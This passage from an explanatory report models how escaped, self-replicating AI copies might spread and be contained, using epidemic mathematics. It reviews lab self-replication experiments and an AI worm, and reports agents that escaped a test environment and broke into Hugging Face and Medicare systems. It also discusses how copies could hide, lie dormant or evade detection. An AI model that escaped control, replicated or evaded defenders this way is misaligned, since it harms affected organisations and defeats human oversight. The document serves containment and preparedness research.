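That condition is the main weakness of the design. An area with more cases has more records to lose, and one where cases are already rising quickly will have more infections a few weeks later even if no records are lost. Researchers can adjust for earlier trends, but they cannot rule out remaining differences. Infections also cross the borders between areas. Tracers received the missing records as a backlog on top of new cases, so part of the harm may have come from overload and affected people whose own records were never delayed. The study measures the effect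 of a short breakdown in a working system, which may differ from the effect of having no system at all.

Findlater and colleagues, who followed individual contacts, found only slightly more hospital admissions and no effect on deaths. This conflicts less than it seems to with the larger effect found by comparing areas. An earlier phone call does little for a contact who has already caught the disease, but it benefits the people the contact would otherwise have infected, and those they would have infected in turn. A study of hospital admissions and deaths among the contacts themselves leaves out most of these people, whereas a comparison of areas includes them. Other differences between the areas could also have affected that comparison, so the larger effect is plausible but less certain.

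The 2025 rapid review *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* judged the British evidence on contact tracing inconclusive. Twelve of its 13 studies were models, and all 12 reported a positive but modest effect, provided that the programme was well run and people cooperated. The remaining study, a high-quality natural experiment on a failure of the tracing system, found no evidence of an effect. It was probably Findlater and colleagues' study, because the outcomes in the review include hospital admissions. If so, the review's verdict depends heavily on a comparison that was unlikely to capture the main benefit of tracing.

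### Why success is hard to attribute

Outside such accidents, countries introduced tracing together with other measures. The observational studies reviewed in *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* all covered tracing combined with other interventions, so the review could examine the separate effect of tracing only in models.

It is hard to say how much of the success was due to tracing, partly because there is no single correct answer when more than one measure was necessary. Suppose that R0 is 2.5, that distancing halves transmission, and that isolation and tracing prevent 35% of what remains. R is then about 0.8 and the epidemic shrinks. R would be 1.25 with distancing alone and about 1.6 with isolation and tracing alone, so the epidemic would grow in either case.

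Border controls also make it harder to judge how well tracing worked. They reduce the number of transmission chains that have to die out, but don't lower R. If R is 1.3 and k is 0.16, there is a 25% chance that the chains started by 20 infected arrivals all die out. Halving the number of arrivals would raise this to 50%, and tracing that lowers R by 15% would instead raise it to 58%. Doing both would raise it to about 75%, but a government that did both couldn't tell from the outcome which measure made the difference.

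*Looking under the lamp-post* describes how many countries in Asia and the Pacific used contact tracing, isolation and strict testing to limit the spread of the virus for the first two years of the pandemic. Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were among them, but LBC reports that the British inquiry also credits all three with early border controls. Britain let travellers in with almost no restrictions, and 6.8 million people arrived by air in February 2020. Comparing death rates between Britain and these three countries therefore compares their whole strategies, not just their contact tracing.

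Even with larger datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of contact tracing from other causes. *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population* describes a study by Deng and colleagues of 313 Chinese cities between January and July 2020. When cities' contact tracing was more stringent, they had fewer new cases that day, a week later and two weeks later. Tracing cannot reduce the cases reported on the same day, because those people caught the virus earlier. The same-day correlation must have another cause, such as other measures that the cities tightened at the same time, and that cause could also explain some of the later correlations.

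### Small reductions when R is close to 1

Cutting R by 15% does very little against an uncontrolled epidemic, but it can determine whether an outbreak is contained when other measures have already brought R close to 1. The table shows the effect of this cut on outbreaks that start from 20 cases, assuming that k is 0.16 and that tracing does not change k.

| R without tracing | R with tracing | All chains end without tracing | All chains end with tracing |
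|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 59% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 1.11 | 25% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 1.28 | 12% | 27% |
| 2.5 | 2.13 | 1% | 2% |

The same is true of an epidemic too large to die out by chance. If R falls from 1.1 to 0.94, a thousand new infections per generation shrink to about 500 after ten generations instead of growing to about 2,600.

*Fundamental limitations of contact tracing for COVID-19* (2021) estimates that R was about 1.2 in British Columbia in April 2021, and that contacts were called about five days after a patient's first symptoms, even when everything went well. If half of contacts were reached and isolated, tracing prevented only 8% of onward transmission, so R would have been about 1.3 without it. Stopping growth required preventing 23%, which the province could have achieved by shortening the delay from five days to three, for example with automatic text messages like those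 Taiwan used. Reaching every contact, but still after five days, would have left R at 1.08.

Control is also fragile when R is close to 1. In another example from *Fundamental limitations of contact tracing for COVID-19*, tracing lowers R from 1.33 to 0.9. The epidemic starts to grow again once tracers need to make about 30% more calls than they can manage, which a single superspreading event or a holiday could cause.

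## What is known about the spread and detection of escaped AI copies

Nobody has reported an outbreak of escaped AI copies, so researchers cannot estimate transmission, delays and detection from thousands of cases, as epidemiologists could for COVID-19 and Ebola. The evidence on spread comes from laboratory experiments on how well AI models can copy themselves. Most of the evidence on detection comes from incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, broke into other organisations' systems.

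### How the terms correspond

An escaped copy is a running instance of an AI model outside the control of its developer or lawful operator. It needs the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds), software that lets the model act, and hardware powerful enough to run it. A file of weights that nobody is running is not an escaped copy.

An infection corresponds to the start of a new working copy that can start others. Isolation corresponds to shutting a copy down, and contact tracing corresponds to following logs, accounts and payments from one copy to the next. Investigators may be able to use a machine's login records to find the copy that broke into it, or a payment for a rented server to find other servers on the same account.

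| Disease | Escaped AI copies | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | Start of a new working copy | In laboratories, as the share of attempts that succeed |
| Generation time | Time from the start of a copy to the start of the copies it makes | In laboratories, from under an hour to about a day |
| Infections per day | Copying rate β: new working copies that one copy starts per unit of time | No, although laboratory results suggest upper limits |
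| R0 | New copies that one copy starts if nobody intervenes | No |
| Dispersion k | How unevenly new copies are spread over the copies that start them | No, although one laboratory study published suitable data |
| Pre-symptomatic share θ | Share of copying that happens before a copy does anything noticeable | No |
| Response delay | Time from the start of a copy to its shutdown | Not for copies; days to months for break-ins by AI agents |
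| Detection fraction f | Share of copies that defenders ever find | No |
| Traced fraction ρ | Share of new copies that investigators find through the copy that started them | No |

### Tests before 2026

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR's report introduced a separate class of threat, AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. AI companies at first treated the ability to replicate as a reason for stricter safeguards, but later relaxed these rules. Anthropic downgraded the ability from a trigger for safeguards to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI also stopped making releases depend on it.

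Over the same period, models became much better at the steps involved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on tasks such as obtaining computing power without help. Models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

A 60% success rate on separate tasks may overstate how often a model could copy itself. If copying took four steps and a model completed each one 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all four 13% of the time. UK AISI also notes that the improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments.

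AISI found no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously, but whether they try seems to depend on the situation. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025, cited by Air and colleagues) reports an experiment in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. SecurityWeek describes another laboratory study in which Anthropic gave three instances of its model Claude conflicting versions of the same programming task. Within four hours, the instances were using self-replicating programs against each other. Such a program counts as an escaped copy only if it also runs the model, but the result suggests that agents can turn to replication without being told to.

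### One copy at a time

Air and colleagues work with Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California. They tested the whole process, including the break-in. In each run, an agent started on one machine and had to break into a second, install a working model there and get it to answer requests. The researchers gave the agent one instruction and then left it alone.

| Model that did the copying | Model it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
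|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |

News reports of a rise from 6% to 81% within a year are therefore correct, and the two Claude models were released only nine months apart. There were so few runs that the 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 2% to 18% for the first figure and 65% to 90% for the second), but they are far from overlapping.

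Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, but it was installing Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), because Claude's own weights stay with Anthropic. Those copies would go on to succeed at Qwen's rate of 19%, so the 81% would apply only to the first step of an outbreak. The highest success rate for a model copying itself was 33%, by the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B.

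Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and that copy started another in Finland, which started a third in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 50 minutes per successful hop, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

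A chain of three shows that repeated copying is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it would happen. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, each against different targets. If each copy had only one attempt, all three steps would succeed about one time in a thousand.

Palisade also published a simulator that uses its measured speeds and success rates to estimate how many copies there would be over time. Highload's *За 12 годин — 13 000 копій* reports that Claude Opus could in theory produce 13,000 copies in 12 hours. If the population starts with a single copy, it doubles about every 53 minutes, which is a copying rate of about 0.8 per hour. Palisade calls this an upper limit and not a forecast. The simulation assumes that every copy always has another suitable machine to attack and that nobody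 shuts any copies down.

### A worm in a network of 33 machines

The longest chains of copying come from a laboratory study by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Older worms exploit a fixed list of flaws, so people can stop them by repairing those flaws. The worm in this study uses an open-weight language model to plan a separate attack on each machine, and it exploited flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

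In one experiment, researchers released a worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and took about five days to reach half of the network. The longest line of descent in each run had 5.1 generations on average and seven at most, so a generation in these lines took an average of 1.4 days or less. Of 954 attacks, 306 (32%) produced a new copy.

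Not all of the 20.4 copies are escaped copies of an AI model, because only five of the 33 machines were set up to run the language model. On the others, the worm installed a smaller program that sent queries to a model elsewhere. In the main experiment, even the five used a shared pool of hardware that the researchers provided. Guan and colleagues tested the full installation separately, and it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

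If most infected machines depend on a few that run the model, shutting down those few could disable the rest at once, which has no counterpart in a disease. But Guan and colleagues designed the worm so that its copies could switch to another machine with a model if the one they were using disappeared.

The number of machines infected by the worm rose at a roughly constant rate and then slowed, whereas an early epidemic grows faster and faster. In a network this small, the copies soon run out of new machines, and those that remain are the hardest to break into. The copies also divided the targets among themselves, so no two attacked the same one.

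### Smaller models on cheaper devices

The largest models need expensive hardware, which limits where copies of them could run. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic warned that models small enough to run on poorly secured household devices might soon be able to replicate (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already perform many of the steps, but still struggled to complete the whole process reliably (Hindustan Times, *Claude maker Anthropic warns AI models can replicate themselves by 2026 end*). Anthropic expected them to do so by the end of the year if they kept improving at the same pace.

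GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model Anthropic tested that completed the whole process. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) reports that the model reached all eight machines in a test network in four of five trials. Anthropic had made the break-ins trivially easy, and called the result an "upper bound on real-world success". GLM-5.2 was too large to run on the machines, so it ran on a separate server and installed a smaller model on each one, much as Claude had installed Qwen in Palisade's experiment.

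Copies on such devices would probably spread slowly. A model that Anthropic ran on 15 linked television boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes to write, and breaking into one machine can require many such steps. Anthropic predicted a doubling time of days but did not measure it. That would be similar to the worm's pace and much slower than the 53 minutes in Palisade's simulator.

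### Why none of this gives a reproduction number

All three groups measured how often copying succeeds when a suitable target is available. The reproduction number (R) also depends on how many suitable targets a copy finds before somebody shuts it down. Suppose a copy tries each machine once and succeeds 33% of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did. If it finds two suitable machines in its lifetime, R is about 0.7 and the copies die out. If it finds four, R is about 1.3 and they may spread. The experiments don't show how many suitable machines a copy would find, because the researchers chose the targets themselves.

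In Palisade's tests, the instructions named the target, which had no defences and was powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the internet would probably be the main obstacle. Every machine in the worm study had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, and every machine could reach every other. Real networks mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones and often separate them from each other.

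No one tried to stop the copies. The worm's copies could keep attacking until the seven days were over, so their infectious period had no natural end. In Palisade's chain, each copy had exactly one target, so it could make at most one new copy.

The final number of copies in the worm study does not provide an estimate of R either. The original agent and the 20.4 copies produced 20.4 copies in total, an average of 0.95 each. In any outbreak that starts from one case, every case except the first has exactly one infector, so this average is always below 1, however large the outbreak. Estimating R requires following cases early, before the targets run out, and knowing which cases have had time to infect others.

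Most, but not all, of these conditions make copying easier than it would be outside the laboratory. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or adapt the software to it. Guan and colleagues left out improvements that would have helped the worm to hide. By the end of 2026, stronger models were available than those used in either study. A determined attacker might therefore exceed the laboratory results, even if an agent would achieve far less against ordinary targets.

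### Would anyone notice?

Copying a large model leaves traces. The files of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert on cyberattacks who was not involved in Palisade's study, argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* also quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this outside a laboratory.

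His argument is strongest for an ordinary office network and weaker for data centres that run AI models, where large transfers are routine and most of the suitable hardware is located. It also applies less to small models, because their files are much smaller.

Companies are often slow to notice ordinary intrusions. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days, from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. That figure covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so it can't be used to estimate the detection fraction. A company that finds half of all intrusions within a day and never finds the rest would have a median of a day or less, but it would still have a poor chance of containing anything that copies itself.

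A copy may also control the machine that holds the evidence, which would make tracing harder. The agents in the worm study sometimes rewrote their own code, so Guan and colleagues checked each machine independently to confirm infections instead of relying on the worm's logs. They could do this because they owned the whole network. Investigators tracing real copies would need every machine's owner to cooperate, and the machines in Palisade's chain were in four countries.

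### Delays in the 2026 incidents

Two incidents at OpenAI give a rough idea of how long people take to discover what AI agents have done. In July 2026, the company was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks for the test. According to The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared*, agents escaped from the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

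The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were the likely attackers. It said so publicly the next day.

The second case took much longer to discover. An OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

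| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Discovery by OpenAI | 20 July | August |
| Disclosure by OpenAI | 21 July, to the public | 10 September, to the government |
| From first occurrence to discovery | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| From discovery to disclosure | 1 day | 10 to 40 days |

The delay before discovery matters most for containment, because a developer cannot shut down agents it does not know about. The delay before disclosure matters when other people must act, for example by searching their own machines for further copies. In the Medicare case, the government could not have begun such a search at OpenAI's request until 12 weeks after the access.

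Both incidents were intrusions by agents, not growing populations of copies. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. These agents were already running in OpenAI's evaluation, and more of them joined the attack as it went on. There is no report that they started new copies of the model on Hugging Face's machines. The incident therefore gives a figure for the delay, but not for the copying rate.

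The delays in these two cases may also be a poor guide to the delays for escaped copies. OpenAI could examine records of its own agents and shut them down. If an open-weight model were running on stolen hardware, no company would hold such records, and each machine's owner would have to find and remove the copy. But a copy that attacks many machines may be easier to notice than a single intrusion. Two cases are too few to show whether escaped copies would be found sooner or later than these agents were, and incidents that are still undiscovered may have longer delays than either.

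Later reports have not added a case of replication in the wild. In October, Antena 3's *Modelele AI ar putea ajunge să se multiplice singure pe televizoare* described findings by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, that AI agents had apparently tried to break into government websites in the United States and Canada. The evidence suggested that Google and OpenAI had developed the agents. These were again attempted intrusions, with no sign that the agents had copied themselves.

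### Preparedness

A year before these incidents, the research organisation RAND examined whether governments and companies were ready for an AI system that escapes human control. Its report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found gaps at every stage of a response.

Governments and developers did not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with few independent checks. This approach works worst for open-weight models, because people can run and modify them without being monitored. There was also no agreed equivalent of a case definition, which health services need before they can count cases or estimate what share they miss.

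There was also no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommended that companies set up and practise procedures for raising the alarm, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. In the Medicare case, a duty to report within three days, for example, would have removed between one and five weeks of the delay, but none of the six weeks or more before OpenAI knew.

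They considered ordinary security measures such as firewalls essential for containment but possibly insufficient, and warned that any measure might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed it. They recommended preparing fast, flexible containment measures but did not specify how fast. The speed needed depends on the copying rate and on the share of copies that defenders can find.

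Somani and colleagues also advised governments to track computing resources. This could help with detection and tracing, because large models can run only on powerful hardware, and rented hardware leaves payment records. It would help much less if small models became able to replicate on household devices, which nobody registers and whose owners rarely check what is running on them.

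## How fast defenders would have to respond to a few escaped AI copies

The branching process behind the outbreak models also shows how quickly defenders would have to shut down a few escaped AI copies. The numbers in the three calculations below are illustrative, not estimates, because nobody has measured how fast such copies would spread or how many defenders would find. The calculations assume at first that copies behave independently and always find another suitable machine.

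### Response speed and detection

Suppose that each running copy starts β new copies a day. Defenders find a share f of all copies and shut each of them down a time D after it started. They never find the rest, which run for a longer time L until something else ends them, such as an owner wiping the machine. An undetected copy starts βL new copies, which is R0. A detected copy starts only βD, so the average over all copies is

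R = (1 − f)R0 + fβD

Reliable containment requires this to be below 1.

If an escaped AI makes one new copy every two days (β = 0.5 a day) and each copy lasts ten days, R0 is 5. If defenders find 90% of copies, the 10% they miss contribute 0.5 to R. To keep R below 1, the detected copies must contribute less than 0.5, so D, the average time a detected copy runs before it is isolated, must be below 0.5/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.1 days. If defenders find only 80%, the copies they miss already bring R to 1, and responding faster to the rest can't bring it below 1. The same limit on undetected cases applies to a disease.

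| Share of copies found | Contribution of missed copies to R | Longest response delay that keeps R below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | None |
| 85% | 0.75 | 14 hours |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.1 days |
| 95% | 0.25 | 1.6 days |
| 100% | 0 | 2 days |

Better detection gives defenders the most extra time when their detection rate is just above the limit. Raising it from 85% to 90% adds about half a day, nearly doubling the time they have.

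A response that leaves R above 1 can still succeed by luck. If defenders find 80% of copies and shut them down after one day, R is 1.4. Assuming copies start new ones at random moments, the descendants of a single copy die out 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% with no response. If five copies escape, all their descendants die out only 31% of the time.

The copying rate affects what share of copies defenders must find and how quickly they must shut them down. If copies still last ten days but each starts a new one only every four days, half as often as before, R0 falls to 2.5. Defenders who find 90% of copies then have 3.3 days to shut them down, three times as long as before. Palisade's simulator gives an upper limit of about 0.8 new copies an hour from each existing copy. With a ten-day lifetime, R0 would then be about 190. Defenders would have to find more than 99.5% of copies,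 and even if they found every one, they would have to shut them down within about 75 minutes on average.

### A late start

So far, we have assumed that defenders begin removing copies as soon as the first one starts. Suppose instead that one copy multiplies unopposed for a time T, and that defenders then remove each copy at 80% of the rate at which it starts new ones.

The next thing to happen to a copy is then either its removal, with probability 0.8/1.8, or the start of a second copy, with probability 1/1.8. In the second case, the descendants of both copies have to die out. The extinction probability q of one copy's descendants therefore satisfies

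q = (0.8 + q²)/1.8

The smaller solution is q = 0.8.

When defenders begin, the number of copies depends on chance. Let p = e^(−βT) be the probability that the first copy has not yet started another. The probability that there are exactly n copies is p(1 − p)^(n−1), and the descendants of n copies all die out with probability qⁿ. Adding up the possibilities gives

chance of containment = pq / (1 − q(1 − p))

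If five initial copies multiply independently, the chance for all five is this chance raised to the fifth power. The table gives the delay in doublings of the average number of copies. At a copying rate of 0.5 a day, each doubling takes 1.4 days.

| Doublings before the response | Days at β = 0.5 | Average copies from one | Containment from one copy | Containment from five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
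| 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 67% | 13% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 8 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 6.9 | 32 | 11% | Below 0.01% |

The 11% chance of containment in the last row comes mainly from cases in which the copies happened to spread slowly before defenders responded. The number of copies after five doublings averages 32 but varies a lot, because the first copy sometimes takes days to start another. Almost three quarters of the 11% comes from cases in which defenders face five copies or fewer. If there were always exactly 32, containment would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

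Part of the delay may come from working out what is happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the American president on a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through computer networks worldwide. At a copying rate of 0.5 a day, the number of copies would double about five times in a week. The designers chose that interval, so it is not evidence of how long a real investigation would take. However, RAND lists attributing the attack correctly among the main needs that emerged from the exercise.

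Defenders can start late and still contain the outbreak if they remove copies faster than the copies multiply. Suppose each copy starts new ones at a rate of 0.5 a day, and defenders remove each copy at a rate of 1 a day. The average number of copies then halves every 1.4 days, so it takes about a week to fall from 32 to one and about three weeks from 32,000. This assumes that defenders can remove any number of copies at once. Even then, a late start gives the copies more time to do damage.

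### Limited capacity

Real defenders have a limited number of investigators and need each machine's owner to cooperate. Suppose they can remove 100 copies a day in total. If each copy makes new ones at a rate of 0.5 a day, 200 copies make 100 new ones a day, and removals only just keep up. Defenders who start when there are 150 copies would remove them all in about three days, but if they start at 250, the number of copies grows faster each day.

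Five copies that multiply unopposed reach 200 after an average of 7.4 days. OpenAI took nine days to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. In that time, the five copies would grow to 450, and defenders would then need to remove more than 225 a day.

Adding investigators after the copies have spread gains defenders little time. Doubling their capacity raises the limit to 400 copies, which gives them only 1.4 more days, and increasing it tenfold gives them 4.6 more days. Halving the copying rate also raises the limit to 400, but the copies would then take 17.5 days to reach it. If the number of copies doubled every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's simulator, defenders who could remove 100 copies a day could handle only about five copies and would be close to losing control from the start.

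### One action can remove many copies

A cloud provider could shut down every copy running on an account by closing it, whereas doctors have to isolate patients one at a time. This makes containment easier than in the capacity calculation. If each of 100 actions a day removes ten copies, the limit rises from 200 copies to 2,000. Five copies would take 12 days to reach that number.

The advantage is largest when many copies depend on the same thing, such as an account or a server that runs the model. Copies could reduce it by spreading across many accounts and companies. If defenders found the most accessible groups first, each later action would also remove fewer copies.

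Repairing a software flaw lowers the copying rate by preventing new copies on machines that had the flaw, but it does not shut down copies that are already running. If half of the suitable machines had the flaw and everyone repaired it immediately, the copying rate might halve. The effect would be smaller against an AI that can find another way into each machine, as the experimental worm of Guan and colleagues did.

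### Identical copies can share the same fate

Two copies of a model may behave almost identically, unlike two people infected with the same virus, who have different habits and different doctors. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, published in September 2026, uses an epidemic model to study how harmful behaviour spreads between AI agents. It treats independent failures only as a baseline, because shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster.

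Detection could also be correlated across copies. Suppose a method has an 80% chance of recognising a particular model, and finds every copy if it does and none if it doesn't. If defenders shut down the copies they find within a day, the chance of containment is about 80%, whether there are one or five initial copies. When each copy had the same 80% chance of being detected independently, the chance of containment with five initial copies was 31%.

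When detection is good, containment is less certain if the copies are all found or all missed together. If defenders find 90% of copies, each independently of the others, and shut them down within a day, R is 0.95 and containment is certain. If 90% is instead the chance that defenders can recognise the model at all, they have a 10% chance of missing every copy. Using several detection methods would reduce this risk, but only if no single trick defeats them all.

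### Copies can hide, wait and change

An undetected patient usually recovers or dies, but an undetected copy can run for as long as it has a machine. If better hiding let undetected copies last twenty days instead of ten, R0 would double from 5 to 10. Defenders would then have to find more than 90% of copies instead of more than 80%, even if shutdown were instant.

A copy could also stop running and start again months later from a stored file. This would slow the spread, because a dormant copy starts no new copies, but it would also make it harder to know when the danger is over. A fixed wait, like the 42 days used to declare an Ebola outbreak over, would not be enough, because a file can stay in storage for years. The closest parallel is Ebola virus that persists in survivors.

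Removing copies can also leave behind the ones that are harder to remove. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) compares this with antibiotics that kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Suppose that, under the defenders' measures, 99 out of 100 copies each start an average of 0.5 new copies, while the other one hides better and starts an average of 1.5, and that all copies pass on their abilities. The table shows the average numbers.

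| Generation | Easily found | Better hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 6 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| 10 | Below 1 | 58 | 58 |

The total number of copies falls for five generations before it rises. The average R is about 0.5 at first, so a defender who measured only that would expect the copies to die out. In practice, whether the total rises again depends on whether copies differ in ways that their successors inherit. Exact copies of the same file, with the same instructions, would have few differences for selection to act on.

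Cadotte also proves that two kinds of copies can each decline alone but grow together. For example, one kind might steal passwords that help the other break into machines, while the second finds computing power for the first. Each copy might then start an average of 0.8 new copies when only its own kind is present but 1.2 when both are, so testing one kind at a time would miss the growth.

Changing tactics can cause a similar failure. In another of Cadotte's examples, either of two sets of rules would eliminate the population if applied continuously, but alternating between them makes the population double every generation. This could happen if copies on rented servers mostly start copies on household devices, and vice versa, and defenders always search the place the copies have just left. That would require unlucky timing, so the example is more a warning about partial measures than a likely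 course of events.

### New escapes and limited resources

The calculations start from one escape, but copies might keep escaping. Public health has the same problem with imported cases. If R is 0.5, each escape leads to an average of two copies in total, including the first, and all of them eventually disappear. Ten escapes a week would still lead to about 20 new copies a week. Cadotte shows that if a growing population of authorised agents keeps producing unauthorised copies, the expected number of those copies can grow without limit in this way. Defenders would then have to stop the escapes as well as remove the copies.

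Limits on computing power and money help the defenders. An epidemic in a large city begins with millions of susceptible people, but a large AI model can run on relatively few machines. OpenAI took at least 44 days to discover the Medicare access. If the number of copies grew exponentially at a rate of 0.5 a day for that long, five copies would become 18 billion. There isn't enough hardware to run that many, so growth would have to slow long before then.

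A shortage of hardware helps containment only if it slows the copies while defenders can still deal with them. If the response fails at 200 copies, a limit of 100,000 suitable machines makes no difference. Scarcity would help earlier if each copy had to spend days looking for a suitable machine. Air and colleagues expect containment to become much harder once copying works on consumer hardware, because many more machines would then be suitable.

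Escaped AI copies could rent hardware instead of breaking into computers. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of METR's work on rogue replication, METR judged that even weak agents could obtain hundreds of millions of dollars a year by capturing 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour per advanced AI chip, $200 million would rent about 11,000 chips for a year. The agents would have to keep both the fraud and the rentals hidden, however.

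### Why experts disagree about containment

METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents acquiring enough computing power to run the equivalent of thousands or millions of people. It also judged that authorities could not practically find and shut down hidden computer clusters run by agents with expert cybersecurity skills. But according to Longterm Wiki, METR's researchers disagreed on how likely minimally capable agents were to reach a dangerous scale, which they defined as the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, a powerful AI chip.

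*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that once an AI can replicate reliably, monitoring its use and shutting down servers no longer work. Copies could spread across the world, hide, and improve themselves. Those best at evading detection or making money would replace the others.

The calculations support a weaker version of this argument. An AI that replicates reliably in a test does not necessarily have an R above 1 outside the laboratory. Shutting down servers stops working when defenders miss too many copies or there are more copies than they can remove. An AI that is good at hiding could cause both, but it would need to hide well even in its first days, when losing a few copies might end the outbreak.

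Some researchers are more optimistic because they aim to protect infrastructure instead. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper in which they expect engineers to be able to "design practical safeguards" for American infrastructure against attacks by a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The essay describes such protection as attractive, because it would also work against people who use AI to attack others, but difficult to achieve.

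Protecting infrastructure would keep the impact manageable even if defenders could not find and eliminate every copy. It would lower the copying rate only if the copies needed the protected machines. For example, a power station could become immune to attack while copies kept spreading on household devices.

### RAND's options for an AI that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is the most detailed study of what could be done after early containment fails. Vermeer assumes an AI that has spread worldwide, or is about to, and that threatens human survival or the continuity of the American government. He considers three options the United States might be able to use quickly and without other countries' help: electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the internet, and specialised AI tools. He leaves out local measures, such as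 cutting the power to a data centre.

High-altitude nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. These pulses could destroy copies that nobody had found, which no other measure in this section could do. But the strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. The explosions could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack.

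Shutting down the internet would slow copying but would not remove any copies. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- Withdrawing the routes that direct traffic between networks. This would need control over nearly all the largest network operators, many of them outside the United States.
- Disabling the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States, so this may be the easiest to arrange. Stored records would keep most of the system working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
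- Disconnecting cables and the exchange points where networks meet. Disabling 10 to 20 major exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 existing or planned cables offer other routes.

Even after a complete internet shutdown, defenders would still have to remove the copies, and they would have to coordinate without the internet. The shutdown would slow copying but might also reduce the number of copies removed each day, so it would help only if copying slowed more than removal did. The harm to hospitals, banks and other services would also limit how long a government could keep the internet off.

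Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more promising, although they do not exist yet. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. The hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from many hacked devices.

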